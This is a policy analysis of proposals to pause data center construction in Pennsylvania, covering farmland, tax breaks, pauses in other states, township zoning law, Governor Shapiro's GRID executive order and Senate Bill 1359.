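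Permanent jobs are much scarcer. An earlier version of Stream's project at STAMP, in the town of Alabama, would have employed 122 people full-time at salaries of $80,000 to $120,000, according to a press release carried in Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025). The project would have cost $6.3 billion, or about $52 million per job.

Jobs per acre are a fairer measure for farmland, and data centers do better on it. The earlier STAMP project would have put its 122 jobs on 59 acres, less than half the area of an average Pennsylvania farm. Project Hummingbird, the plan for an old mine in Greene County, would have 150 to 200 permanent jobs on 1,400 acres. Ten average farms would cover about the same area, and to match it each would have to support 15 to 20 jobs, including jobs at suppliers, which few farms do. Pause supporters argue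 more convincingly that the jobs may go to people from elsewhere, while the farmers who lose rented fields already live there.

State senator Gene Yaw expects data centers to follow the pattern of gas drilling. He told the July hearing that Pennsylvanians at first lacked the skills for horizontal drilling but now teach it to others, and that many drilling workers from elsewhere had settled in rural communities with their families, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported. But gas companies have to keep drilling new wells to maintain output, whereas a data center needs most of its workers only during construction. The building trades would get the same steady work only if developers kept building new campuses for years.

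Yaw also argued that farmers depend on data centers, because GPS-guided tractors use stored data to control planting and fertilizer. This is a good reason to keep existing data centers open but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause on new ones, since there is no sign that farm software is short of computing capacity.

### Local taxes and the state's tax break

Data centers can pay for a large part of a county's budget, but the share depends on what the county is allowed to tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, taxes the computers inside them as business property. The rate has been a little over $4 per $100 of assessed value. The county assesses equipment at 50% of its original cost in the first year, then at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the following years.

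On $1 billion of computers, that comes to around $20 million in the first year and $60 million over five years, after which the owner may well replace them and start again. Data centers pay Loudoun hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the county has been able to cut the tax rate on homes.

Pennsylvania's local governments can't copy this, because the state lets them levy property tax only on land and buildings, not on computers. School districts usually receive the largest share of that tax. The developers in Springdale promised a little over $2 million a year in taxes, which is substantial for a small borough, but Pennsylvania townships won't get revenue like Loudoun's.

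The state also gives up revenue. Pennsylvania normally charges 6% sales tax on computers, but it exempts equipment for qualifying data centers. Under rules dating from 2021, an owner must invest at least $75 million and create 25 jobs in a smaller county, or $100 million and 45 jobs in a larger one. The exemption saves the owner $60 million on each $1 billion of equipment. The Shapiro administration projects that it will cost the state $2 billion by 2031, which implies about $33 billion of tax-free purchases.

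The exemption costs Pennsylvania the full $60 million per billion only if the campus would have come anyway, because the state would never have collected the tax from a developer who chose another state. Most states offer similar tax breaks, and the Data Center Coalition counts taxes among the factors that decide where its members build. But access to power is harder to replace than a tax break, so the exemption probably goes to a fair number of projects that would have come without it.

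In New York, Stream asked for $471.6 million in sales and mortgage tax exemptions for the earlier STAMP data center project, or about $3.9 million per job, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Stream proposes large data center in Genesee County, New York*. The exemptions would cover nearly 39 years of wages for all 122 employees at $100,000 a year each. The county's development agency expected the project to bring in $218.4 million of local revenue, less than half the value of the exemptions, though some of the forgone tax would have gone to the state.

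In July, the Farm Bureau's official witness listed tax breaks among the organization's concerns. An exemption leaves a developer with more money to bid for land, while competing farmers get no help matching the offer. The state forgoes $60 million in tax on $1 billion of computers, which would protect almost 17,000 acres at the roughly $3,550 an acre that the Shapiro administration has paid to preserve farms.

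Farmers also get tax breaks. Pennsylvania exempts most farm machinery from sales tax, and its Clean and Green program lets counties assess farmland at its value for farming instead of its market price. An opponent could fairly ask why the state should exempt farm machinery but not servers. The bureau could answer that Clean and Green rewards owners for keeping land open, and that owners who convert it owe up to seven years of back taxes with interest. The legislature could repeal the data center exemption without imposing a moratorium.

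Yaw's comparison to gas drilling is more useful on local revenue than on jobs. Pennsylvania charges gas companies an impact fee on each shale well and sends much of the money to the places where they drill. Yaw credited the fee with about $3 billion for communities in his district, but that is close to the total for the whole state, so his district must have received far less. Still, the fee gives host communities money they wouldn't get from property taxes, and data centers pay no similar fee. Charging them one would address part of the farmers' complaint, and legislators might find it easier to pass before the campuses are built.

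### Would the projects go elsewhere?

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, predicted that New York's pause would push investment out of the state. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that "twelve months is far too long," WAMC reported.

Singapore's experience gives that prediction some support. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the region's fastest-growing markets. Johor also had cheaper land and more room, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

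A one-year pause may matter less in Pennsylvania, where getting a grid connection or a gas turbine for a large campus can take several years. A developer that could keep working on those during the pause might lose little time, but one that was ready to build would lose the full year, and some buyers of its computing capacity might be unable to wait.

If developers moved their data centers to Ohio or Virginia, that would be the worst outcome for Pennsylvania's farmers as electricity customers. They would still pay capacity prices set by demand across PJM, while the jobs and property taxes went to another state. But they would keep the farmland, and some local power lines might become unnecessary. The threat to leave also gets weaker as more states restrict construction. By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to do so (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks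 a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

### New York's statewide pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the country's first statewide data center pause on 14 July 2026. The order only stops New York's environmental department from granting discretionary permits, which it can refuse on the merits, to data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Applications the department had deemed complete by 14 July can proceed.

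The order covers expansions as well as new sites. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that it exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing and Empire AI, a research consortium. Local governments can still approve projects. Developers that need only routine state permits can still proceed, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), so a campus designed to need no discretionary state permit could avoid the pause.

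New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both votes exceeded the two thirds of members needed to override a veto, though the legislature rarely overrides one. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the quickest way to act while negotiations continued.

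| | Hochul's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length | Until an environmental study is finished, expected to take about a year | One year |
| Other provisions | Guidance for towns negotiating benefits from developers | Separate electricity and water rates for large data centers; public hearings before permits |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Unsigned |

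State senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's main sponsors, stood beside Hochul at the signing of the order in July. On 2 December, Gonzalez spoke at a rally in New York. Many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted Hochul to sign the bill, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes.

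New York's order is less than five months old, which is too recent to see effects on electricity bills or investment. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May, but there is no public count of how many the order has stopped. Many were probably years from construction, as in Pennsylvania, so a count of paused projects would overstate what the order had prevented.

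Stream's project at STAMP is the best early test of whether the pause's exceptions will matter more than its 50-megawatt threshold. The project has grown from about 250 megawatts in the 2025 proposal to 500. In July, WAMC reported that the order would likely affect it. By December, Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* described it as a test of whether the state could influence projects already moving through local approvals. The site is close to the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, and Indigenous land rights are part of the dispute.

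### Oregon, Maine and Maryland

Oregon has joined New York in adopting a pause. Its governor, Tina Kotek, has paused data center permits statewide, and the small city of Umatilla responded by declaring a state of emergency, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency — Over a Permitting Pause* (2026). Oregon law lets cities declare an emergency over "financial loss." Five of the six council members voted for the declaration, which calls on Kotek to reconsider and authorizes the city manager to go to court.

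Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of Oregon's industry. Its city manager said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. Other staff told the council that current reserves were healthy but that the pause could complicate a bond for a new police station and delay the city's long-term plan. The immediate damage looks modest. More seriously, Umatilla had planned its spending around growth that the state could interrupt. Few Pennsylvania townships depend on data centers nearly that much, and a pause would be less disruptive before they do.

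Maine came close to acting before New York or Oregon. Its legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch. The pauses in New York and Oregon both came from their governors, so a governor's support has so far mattered more than a legislative majority.

Most restrictions have come from counties and towns. Prince George's County, Maryland, paused data center approvals in 2025 while a task force studied the facilities. Inside Climate News reported in a July 2026 headline, linked from Dalban's article, that another Maryland county had adopted a two-year moratorium. County pauses can protect particular farms, but a developer may be able to avoid one just by building in a neighboring county.

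### Do temporary pauses stay temporary?

Opponents can point to New York's own history with fracking, where a pause for study led to a ban almost seven years later. Fracking releases gas from shale by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. In July 2008, Governor David Paterson ordered a new environmental review of high-volume fracking, and the state stopped issuing permits until it was done. The environmental department published a draft of the review in 2009 and a revised one in 2011. In December 2014, after a health review, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban, which took effect the following June. The legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

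Pennsylvania kept drilling, and its gas production rose from about 0.2 trillion cubic feet in 2008 to more than 4 trillion in 2014, while New York's, already small, fell by more than half. Landowners in New York's Southern Tier got none of the royalties that their neighbors in Pennsylvania received, but they also avoided the truck traffic and disputes over contaminated wells that came with drilling there. New York's pause didn't stay temporary, and whether the state chose well is still contested.

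Two other fracking pauses also ended in bans. Maryland adopted a pause in 2015 that was due to expire in October 2017, but it banned fracking in April 2017. The Delaware River Basin Commission held off approving shale gas wells from 2010 and banned fracking in 2021, including in the part of eastern Pennsylvania that drains into the Delaware. Maryland's case is especially awkward for supporters of a data center pause, because a fixed end date didn't prevent a ban.

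Data center pauses have been lifted more often than fracking pauses. Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality stopped approving data centers in 2019 and resumed about a year later, with limits on where they could be built and how much power they could use. Singapore ended its pause in 2022 under stricter efficiency standards, and the following year it chose four operators to share about 80 megawatts. Both areas already had large data center industries, which their governments wanted to keep. New York and Maryland had almost no shale gas industry to lose when they paused fracking, so a ban was politically easier.

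Foley & Lardner noted that lawyers have compared Hochul's data center order to her handling of New York City's congestion toll in 2024. She halted the toll that June, shortly before it was due to start, and brought it back at a lower price in January 2025.

Pennsylvania's situation is more like Amsterdam's than like New York's in 2008, when New York began its fracking review. Pennsylvania already has data centers, a governor who has courted Amazon, and a gas industry that wants the business, so a permanent ban seems unlikely. A more realistic risk is a pause that drags on, since New York set no deadline for its fracking review or its data center order. If the Farm Bureau wants its pause to remain "temporary," it could ask for one that expires on a set date unless legislators vote to extend it.

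## Can a township or the state lawfully halt data centers for a time?

A Pennsylvania township cannot lawfully impose a moratorium on data centers, though it can often gain about six months by declaring its own zoning invalid. The state legislature very probably could impose a temporary halt, but the governor could do much less alone. The Farm Bureau therefore has to ask the state for a moratorium.

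### Why townships can't call a halt

The leading case comes from Hellam Township in York County. In July 1995, the township stopped approving most new residential subdivisions for a year while it revised its plans, and it later extended the moratorium by two months. In August 1996, about two weeks before the new rules took effect, three landowners filed development plans. The township rejected the plans and said the moratorium would have blocked them anyway.

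The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for the landowners in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001). Pennsylvania municipalities have only the powers that the legislature gives them, expressly or by implication, and the Municipalities Planning Code doesn't mention moratoriums. The township argued that its power to write zoning rules implied a power to pause development while writing them. The court disagreed because it had long treated the power to stop development as separate from the power to regulate it. It ordered the township to judge the landowners' plans under the rules in force when they filed.

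One justice dissented. The majority acknowledged that courts in many other states allow such pauses, but it repeated what the court had told Harrisburg in 1949, that a city wanting this power should ask the legislature for it.

### What the fair share doctrine requires

A township can't permanently ban data centers either. Shaw said townships believe the fair share doctrine obliges each of York County's 72 municipalities to make room for them. That is broadly right for municipalities with their own zoning, but the obligation is smaller than the term "fair share" suggests.

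The name comes from a housing case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Surrick v. ZHB of U. Providence Tp* (1977). Robert Surrick wanted to build apartments and townhouses on 16 acres in Upper Providence Township, about 12 miles from Philadelphia. The township allowed apartments on only 43 of its roughly 3,800 acres, or 1.14%, and that land was also open to more than a dozen other uses. The court asked whether the township was a logical place for growth, how developed it already was, and whether its zoning left too little land for apartments. About a quarter of the township was undeveloped, so the court found the 43 acres inadequate and ordered zoning approval for Surrick's land.

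Those questions don't fit data centers well, since population growth is a poor guide to how many a township should have. Moosic Borough's *Purpose of Municipal Zoning* (2026) notes that fair share challenges usually concern housing but can concern other uses. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1991) also recognized that a municipality may have good reasons to limit commercial growth that wouldn't justify limiting housing.

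The more relevant test for a business is the one the state Supreme Court used in a billboard case, *In re Charlestown Outdoor* (2022). A challenger must first show that the zoning ordinance excludes a legitimate use, either outright or through conditions that nobody can meet. The municipality can still save the ordinance by showing that the exclusion is substantially related to public health, safety, morality or welfare. Exeter Township lost an earlier case at the first step because its 25-square-foot limit on signs excluded standard billboards, which measure 300 or 672 square feet.

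A township that allowed data centers only on lots too small to hold one would probably lose too. It is less clear whether a township that allows small data centers must also allow hyperscale ones. A 5-megawatt data center can still serve customers, unlike a 25-square-foot billboard, which is useless to passing drivers. But a developer could argue that a large AI campus is a different business. No Pennsylvania appeals court appears to have decided this question.

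Each of the 72 municipalities that has its own zoning should therefore leave a realistic place for a data center. It doesn't have to accept every site or open its best farmland, and the planning code requires zoning to protect prime agricultural land. The Monroe County Planning Commission's *Data Center Planning Guide* (2026) recommends putting the largest data centers in industrial areas with enough power, water and sewer capacity. If other permitted businesses later fill those areas, the *Charlestown* decision suggests the municipality doesn't have to rezone more land.

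Leaving data centers out of the ordinance is riskier, because a developer who wins a challenge can ask a court to approve the project on the developer's chosen site. Montgomery Township's solicitor raised this concern, and in March 2026 the township declared its zoning invalid because the zoning made no provision for data centers, North Penn Now reported. But an ordinance doesn't have to name every use to be valid. In 1995, the state Supreme Court upheld one that didn't name mobile home parks, because two districts allowed any use the ordinance didn't specifically exclude.

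### Sharing the obligation

Several municipalities can also meet the obligation together. According to APA Pennsylvania, a planners' association, state law has let municipalities plan jointly since 1968, and the legislature authorized joint zoning in 1978 after developers won exclusionary zoning cases. The state Supreme Court considered how to apply the fair share test to a joint ordinance in *Appeal of Dolington Land Group and Toll Bros., Inc.* (2003).

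Municipalities can also adopt a shared comprehensive plan and keep their own zoning ordinances, as long as the ordinances are generally consistent with the plan. If a developer challenges one municipality's ordinance, the zoning board must consider what the others allow within a reasonable distance. Charlestown had such a plan with five neighbors, and its zoning board rejected the challenge partly because several of them allowed billboards. The Supreme Court didn't review that part of the decision.

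York County therefore doesn't need 72 data center zones. A group of townships could steer data centers to one old industrial site and keep them off the surrounding farms. The host township would get the noise and construction traffic but also most of the property tax, so the others might have to offer help with the costs or ask for a share of the revenue. The planning code lets them share taxes, but negotiating these arrangements could take years.

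### Gaining six months with a curative amendment

The planning code gives municipalities one limited way to gain time, called a municipal curative amendment. A municipality can declare all or part of its zoning ordinance "substantively invalid" and take up to 180 days to fix it. During that time, it doesn't have to consider developers' challenges to the parts it declared invalid.

Falls Township, where Amazon is building on the old steel mill site, declared part of its zoning ordinance invalid on 27 July 2026, according to *Falls Twp. Declares Part Of Zoning Ordinance 'Invalid' After Data Center Outcry* (2026). The resulting 180-day period runs until 23 January 2027. Thousands of residents had signed petitions against Amazon's campus, but the township had approved it in March 2025 and construction continues, so any new rules will mainly affect future developers.

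East Whiteland Township, in Chester County, had started the same process on 31 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *East Whiteland will revise its data center zoning ordinance* (2026) reported that the township would stop accepting new data center applications for up to 180 days. The pause didn't stop the proposal that had caused the protests, a plan to enlarge an already approved data center by 60%.

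Officials describe the effect of a curative amendment differently. Falls' solicitor called it a "protective mechanism" against challenges to the ordinance. Center Township's supervisors said theirs would halt all data center and power plant development for 180 days, according to the Butler Eagle's *Center Township places moratorium on data center development* (2026). The difference matters more where zoning already allows data centers, because a developer could file an ordinary application and argue that the township has to process it. It matters little where zoning allows none, since a developer would have to challenge the ordinance to build there. The *Naylor* court described the procedure as an express power to invalidate zoning for up to 180 days, which helps the townships, but it didn't have to decide the limits of that power.

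A bigger weakness of the process is its timing. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *New bill would create critical pause button for data center development* says that a developer can block the process by filing first and that a municipality can use it only once every three years. The proposed bill would let municipalities pause applications for 180 days without declaring their zoning invalid.

Developers also have some protection once they file a land development plan. The law firm Babst Calland, in *Pending Ordinance Doctrine Does Not Apply to Land Development Applications*, describes a case in which a court held that a township couldn't reject a developer's plan under an ordinance it enacted after the developer filed. A township therefore does better to change its ordinance before a developer files. Upper Merion Township began amending its zoning when officials heard that a developer was looking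 at sites, News From The States reported.

### What municipalities without zoning can do

Roughly 32% of Pennsylvania's local governments, or about 820, have no zoning. Developers therefore have no zoning ordinance to challenge under the fair share doctrine, but these governments also have none to declare invalid, so they can't use a curative amendment to gain time. Many are small rural townships where a developer could combine several farms into one site.

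Townships can still use a subdivision and land development ordinance to regulate how a developer lays out a site, including its roads, drainage and utilities. If a township has no such ordinance, the county's normally applies. Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* describes an amendment to the county's ordinance that the commissioners proposed in February 2026, before any developer had submitted a data center proposal. The Keystone reported that at an April hearing, Lurgan Township supervisor Brian Zimmerman thanked the commissioners for helping the "forgotten townships" and said his township could adopt the county's text with few changes.

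Such an ordinance can make a data center safer and less disruptive, but it generally can't reserve good soil for farming or send the project to a brownfield. A township that wants those powers needs zoning. It can write its own ordinance, join its neighbors' or ask the county to zone the area. Each option takes time, and a developer who files a plan before the new zoning takes effect may not be bound by it. A statewide pause would be especially useful in townships without zoning if they used it to adopt zoning.

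### Could the legislature impose a pause?

The legislature can give townships the moratorium power that the *Naylor* court said they lack, or it can suspend approvals statewide. A statewide pause wouldn't make townships violate the fair share doctrine. In *Charlestown*, a state highway rule prevented billboards in the only district where the township allowed them, and the court held that this didn't make the township's zoning exclusionary.

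Developers could still challenge the pause under the state constitution, which protects property rights. They would probably cite a 1971 opinion in which the state Supreme Court said it would be "constitutionally impermissible" for a municipality to call "time out" on all development. But that opinion concerned municipal power. When the court quoted it in *Naylor*, it also said the legislature could authorize temporary halts "with proper safeguards". A halt limited to large data centers, with a clear purpose and an end date, should be fairly easy to defend.

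The other main challenge would be that the pause takes property without compensation. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The landowners argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, automatically entitled them to compensation.

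The court ruled against them six to three. It said judges should weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the nature of the government's action, and that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The dissenters thought a long ban on all use was no different from the government leasing the land, which it would have to pay for.

A data center pause would restrict most owners much less than the Tahoe moratorium did, because they could still farm the land, build something else or sell it. At 5% annual interest, an owner whose sale was delayed by 32 months would lose about 13% of the price. The US Supreme Court has upheld land use restrictions that reduced a property's value by about three quarters, so an ordinary delay is unlikely to require compensation. An owner who lost the sale would have a stronger claim, but would still have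 to show that the pause caused the loss and went too far.

A developer with a half-built campus would have the strongest case, because it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars relying on approvals it already had. An open-ended pause would also be harder to defend than a fixed one, because if the study took four years, the owners' losses would grow and the state would have more trouble calling the halt temporary.

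### Projects already filed or approved

The planning code generally protects developers from changes to local rules for five years after a municipality approves their plans. The legislature enacted that protection and could suspend it, subject to the constitutional limits on takings and retroactive laws. It could also tell state agencies to stop processing pending permit applications.

If the legislature wants the pause to cover applications already on file, it should say so explicitly. Pennsylvania courts presume that a law isn't retroactive unless the legislature clearly intended it to be. Without clear wording, the developers of the 27 data centers with permit applications on file by November could spend much of the pause arguing in court about whether it applied to them.

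The legally safest moratorium would stop only new applications and let construction continue on approved projects, but it would protect the least farmland in the short term. A middle option would pause filed applications but let a developer seek an exemption by showing that it had spent heavily in good faith. That would reduce the legal risk, though someone would have to decide each case.

### Could Governor Shapiro order a pause?

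Governor Shapiro can direct state agencies but can't use an executive order to rewrite the planning code or cancel townships' duties under it. His existing order only makes DEP wait for local approval. An order to stop reviewing data centers' permit applications would be more like New York's pause and harder to defend in court. Developers could argue that the environmental laws require DEP to decide on a complete application even if the governor orders it not to.

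Even if that order survived, townships would still have to process zoning and land development applications. A data center that had its state permits, or needed very few, could proceed.

The governor could also use emergency powers, but they are a poor way to halt data centers. In 2020, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld Governor Tom Wolf's order closing many businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying partly on *Tahoe-Sierra* to decide that the temporary closures weren't a taking. But the following year, voters amended the state constitution so that a disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Shapiro would also have to justify calling planned data centers a disaster after encouraging companies to build them for more than a year.

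### The environmental rights clause

Pennsylvania's constitution gives the public a right to clean air, pure water and the preservation of the environment's natural, scenic and historic values. It also makes the state the trustee of public natural resources for present and future generations. At the July meeting in Falls Township, a resident cited these protections while questioning officials about the Amazon campus.

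The environmental rights clause had little practical force until *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). A state law had required municipalities to allow some gas drilling operations in every zoning district, including residential ones. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down that requirement by four votes to two. Three of the four justices relied on the clause, and the fourth relied on due process. In 2017, a majority of the court adopted a similar reading of the clause in a case about money from gas leases on state land.

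The clause would help the state defend a pause meant to protect groundwater or air quality. It would be less help in defending one meant to lower electricity bills or keep farmland affordable, because those aren't clearly environmental purposes. The clause doesn't require the legislature to stop data centers, and it hasn't given townships the general power to impose moratoriums that they lack under the planning code.

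*Robinson Township* could matter more if the legislature tried to force townships to accept data centers. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority* describes a proposal that would override local data center zoning and automatically approve applications that a municipality didn't decide in time. Opponents could argue that the proposal repeats what the court rejected for gas drilling. The comparison would be strongest if the law allowed data centers in residential areas rather than only on industrial land.

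### Could the federal government override a pause?

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly concerned how companies develop and use AI, not where they put data centers. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order seeking a national AI law that would override many state rules. Under the order, the proposed law should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

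Trump also signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centers and open federal land to them. Projects on private land still need state and local approvals, so the order wouldn't stop Pennsylvania from pausing a data center on a farm.

A pause could still conflict with federal law in some cases. The Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide on a complete permit application for certain major new sources of pollution, which could include a large gas plant built for a data center. If the pause also covered power lines, the Third Circuit's Transource ruling would make it hard to block a line that PJM had selected for regional needs. The legislature could avoid most of these conflicts by pausing only the data centers and leaving regional lines and power plants to their usual regulators. Congress probably has the power to override even that narrower pause, because data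 centers serve customers across state lines, but it would have to pass a new law to do so.

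## What has Pennsylvania's government done, and could a statewide pause pass?

Pennsylvania's government has regulated large data centers more tightly but hasn't halted them. Governor Shapiro did most of this by executive order in August 2026, after the legislature had agreed on little beyond a reporting requirement. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so more regulation is likely. A statewide pause is much less likely, because Shapiro hasn't backed one and the only known committee vote on a pause was heavily against it.

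### How Shapiro changed course

Shapiro was still promoting data centers in his February 2026 budget address, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to rein in new data center development* (2026). On 3 February he also announced standards for developers, called the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements. His administration published the details on 27 May, according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026).

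The following week his Republican opponent, state treasurer Stacy Garrity, called for a "total data center pause". Garrity had supported the industry but now dismissed GRID as "damage control" for Shapiro's record, according to E&E News' *Pennsylvania’s GOP candidate for governor calls for data center moratorium*.

In June the House passed House Bill 2650, which would write GRID into law. By August it had passed nine data center bills, according to state representative Liz Hanbidge's *Data Centers*. The Republican-controlled Senate was the obstacle. In May one of its leaders, Joe Pittman, said he didn't "think we should be looking at individual bills right now" (Huangpu 2026, *What's next for data centers in Pa.?*). The only data center measure to pass with the state budget was a requirement to report energy and water use, according to the Kleinman Center's *Data Center Regulation or Not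 in Pennsylvania Part 1*. A repeal of the sales tax exemption died in the Senate.

Shapiro signed his executive order on 18 August. At the press conference, he accused "predatory" developers of bullying communities with projects that had no power supply, financing or tenant. He said only five projects had the permits they needed to begin operating.

Shapiro said he had listened to residents and local officials. He was also running for reelection while public opinion was turning against the industry. WHYY reported that a national poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% of Americans opposed new data center construction, up 12 points in four months. The poll didn't measure Pennsylvanians' views separately, and people who oppose construction may not support a legal halt.

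### What the order requires

GRID covers energy costs, the environment, jobs and openness with the public. Developers may have to arrange their own power, pay for grid upgrades, control pollution and make hiring commitments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). They also have to offer community benefit agreements, which are contracts that can limit noise, lighting and traffic or require payments to the host community.

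The order covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, which includes nearly any AI campus. It applies to permit applications filed after 18 August (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Executive Order 2026-05*, 2026). Developers had filed applications for 20 data centers by then. The new procedure doesn't apply to those applications, but it does apply to any later ones for the same projects.

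The main enforcement tool is a consent order and agreement, a binding contract between a developer and DEP. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office announced in *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026) that agencies would "require all data center proposals" to comply with GRID. But under a separate procedure in the order, developers who don't sign an agreement can still get permits after a longer wait.

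If a developer signs, DEP reviews its applications as they arrive. It issues each permit once the developer has all its local zoning and land development approvals and has shown that the project fits the local comprehensive plan. If a developer doesn't sign, DEP won't start reviewing until the developer has those local approvals and any water authorizations it needs. DEP then issues no permits until it has reviewed all the applications.

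Suppose a township takes 12 months to approve a campus, and DEP needs four months to review the earthmoving permit and 12 to review the air permit. A developer that signed could have both permits at month 12, because DEP would review them while the township deliberated. One that didn't sign wouldn't have both until month 24. The extra year could be very expensive for a developer with power and a tenant ready, but would matter little to one waiting several years for a grid connection.

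The tax exemption may be a stronger incentive. The order directs the Department of Revenue to require new applicants for the exemption to comply with GRID, and the exemption is worth $60 million on each $1 billion of equipment. A developer that met the tax law's conditions but not GRID's might argue that the governor can't add conditions on his own. House Bill 2650 would have settled that question by putting the conditions into law.

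Before Shapiro signed the order, Food & Water Watch organizer Ginny Marcille-Kerslake called GRID "voluntary half-measures" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers*. That description is now too harsh, because a developer that refuses to comply loses time and possibly a large tax break. But Marcille-Kerslake is right that a developer willing to accept those losses can still build.

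Shapiro stopped short of a moratorium partly because he saw the problem as speculative proposals. The order describes most proposals as speculative, with no identified user, and its procedures are meant to weed out weak projects and put conditions on the rest. A moratorium would also have stopped the well-financed projects he had spent a year attracting, and it was doubtful that he had the legal power to impose one alone.

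The order is also less permanent than a law because any governor can rescind it. By its terms, it gives nobody a right to sue, so a farmer who thought DEP had ignored it would have to rely on some other law.

### The order and the Farm Bureau's concerns

The Farm Bureau published its paper five weeks after Shapiro signed the order. The order addresses some of the bureau's concerns about costs but does very little about farmland or power lines.

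| Farm Bureau concern | What the order does | What the order leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Building on the best soils | Makes DEP wait for local approvals and proof that the project fits the local plan before issuing permits | A state rule on soil |
| Power lines and eminent domain | Has DEP look for ways to put better wires on existing rights-of-way | Any limit on taking farmland |
| Electricity costs | Has the governor's special counsel press the PUC to charge data centers for the costs they cause | A binding rule, or any control over PJM's capacity price |
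| Water | Requires annual reports on water use, starting by July 2027 | Testing of neighbors' wells |
| Tax breaks | Ties new exemptions to GRID | Repeal of the exemption |
| Time to study | Asks agencies for new regulations and model zoning standards | A halt while they work |

The first row could matter more than it appears to because farmland damage begins with earthmoving, and DEP now can't issue an earthmoving permit for a newly filed project until the township has approved it. A township whose comprehensive plan reserves good soil for farming therefore has more leverage than it had before August. The order helps much less in the roughly 820 municipalities without zoning, where a developer needs fewer local approvals.

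Utilities could also spare some farms by reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power, so that fewer new corridors are needed. But the order only asks DEP to identify ways of removing barriers to this. Reconductoring wouldn't have protected the farmers near Allenwood, who faced a new line to a site that needed its own connection.

The order's claims about electricity costs are broadly consistent with the evidence but somewhat overstated. It attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centers, which matches the market monitor's figures. It also credits Shapiro's price cap with saving consumers more than $30 billion, but the monitor's estimate for the first two capped auctions and PJM's estimate for the latest one total about $26 billion.

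The special counsel is also to seek rules that would cut power to data centers before other customers in an emergency, unless the data centers had secured enough new capacity to meet all their demand. These rules would help dairy and poultry farms. But the PUC is independent of the governor and doesn't have to agree, and the federal rejection of PJM's similar plan in October may make such rules harder to adopt.

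### Senate Bill 1359

Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat from the Philadelphia suburbs, wrote the main bill for a statewide pause, Senate Bill 1359. The pause would last 36 months. Her co-sponsors were Democrat Carolyn Comitta and Republican Rosemary Brown.

The bill's definition of "hyperscale" is much broader than the industry's. It starts at 20 megawatts where the local utility's peak load is at least 2,500 megawatts, and at 1 megawatt where it is lower, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's text. The lower threshold would cover some ordinary commercial data centers. The bill also adds together the demand of affiliated companies and of buildings on one site, so a developer couldn't avoid the definition by splitting up a campus.

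The bill would bar agencies and municipalities from approving pending applications, however long ago developers filed them. That would stop the 27 projects with permit applications on file by November from getting further approvals. The ban also covers permits to begin operating, so developers might finish some buildings already under construction but be unable to open them. In one place the bill refers to "a data center" without the word "hyperscale," so a court might have to decide whether legislators meant to stop smaller ones too.

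The pause would also cover new power plants and transmission lines needed to power a hyperscale data center. This is the most useful part for farmers near a proposed line, because the PUC couldn't approve a line like Allenwood's while the pause lasted. Regional lines would be harder to stop because of the federal Transource ruling.

The bill doesn't require anyone to study the effects of data centers during the pause, although supporters say the pause would give governments time to evaluate them. It doesn't assign an agency, specify questions to answer or set a deadline for a report, so the legislature could know little more when the pause ends than when it began. The bill also sets no rules for what happens after the 36 months.

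Muth told Grid, a Philadelphia magazine, that having her name on a bill reduced its odds of passing "dramatically". She said she had chosen three years deliberately, apparently expecting others to negotiate a shorter pause.

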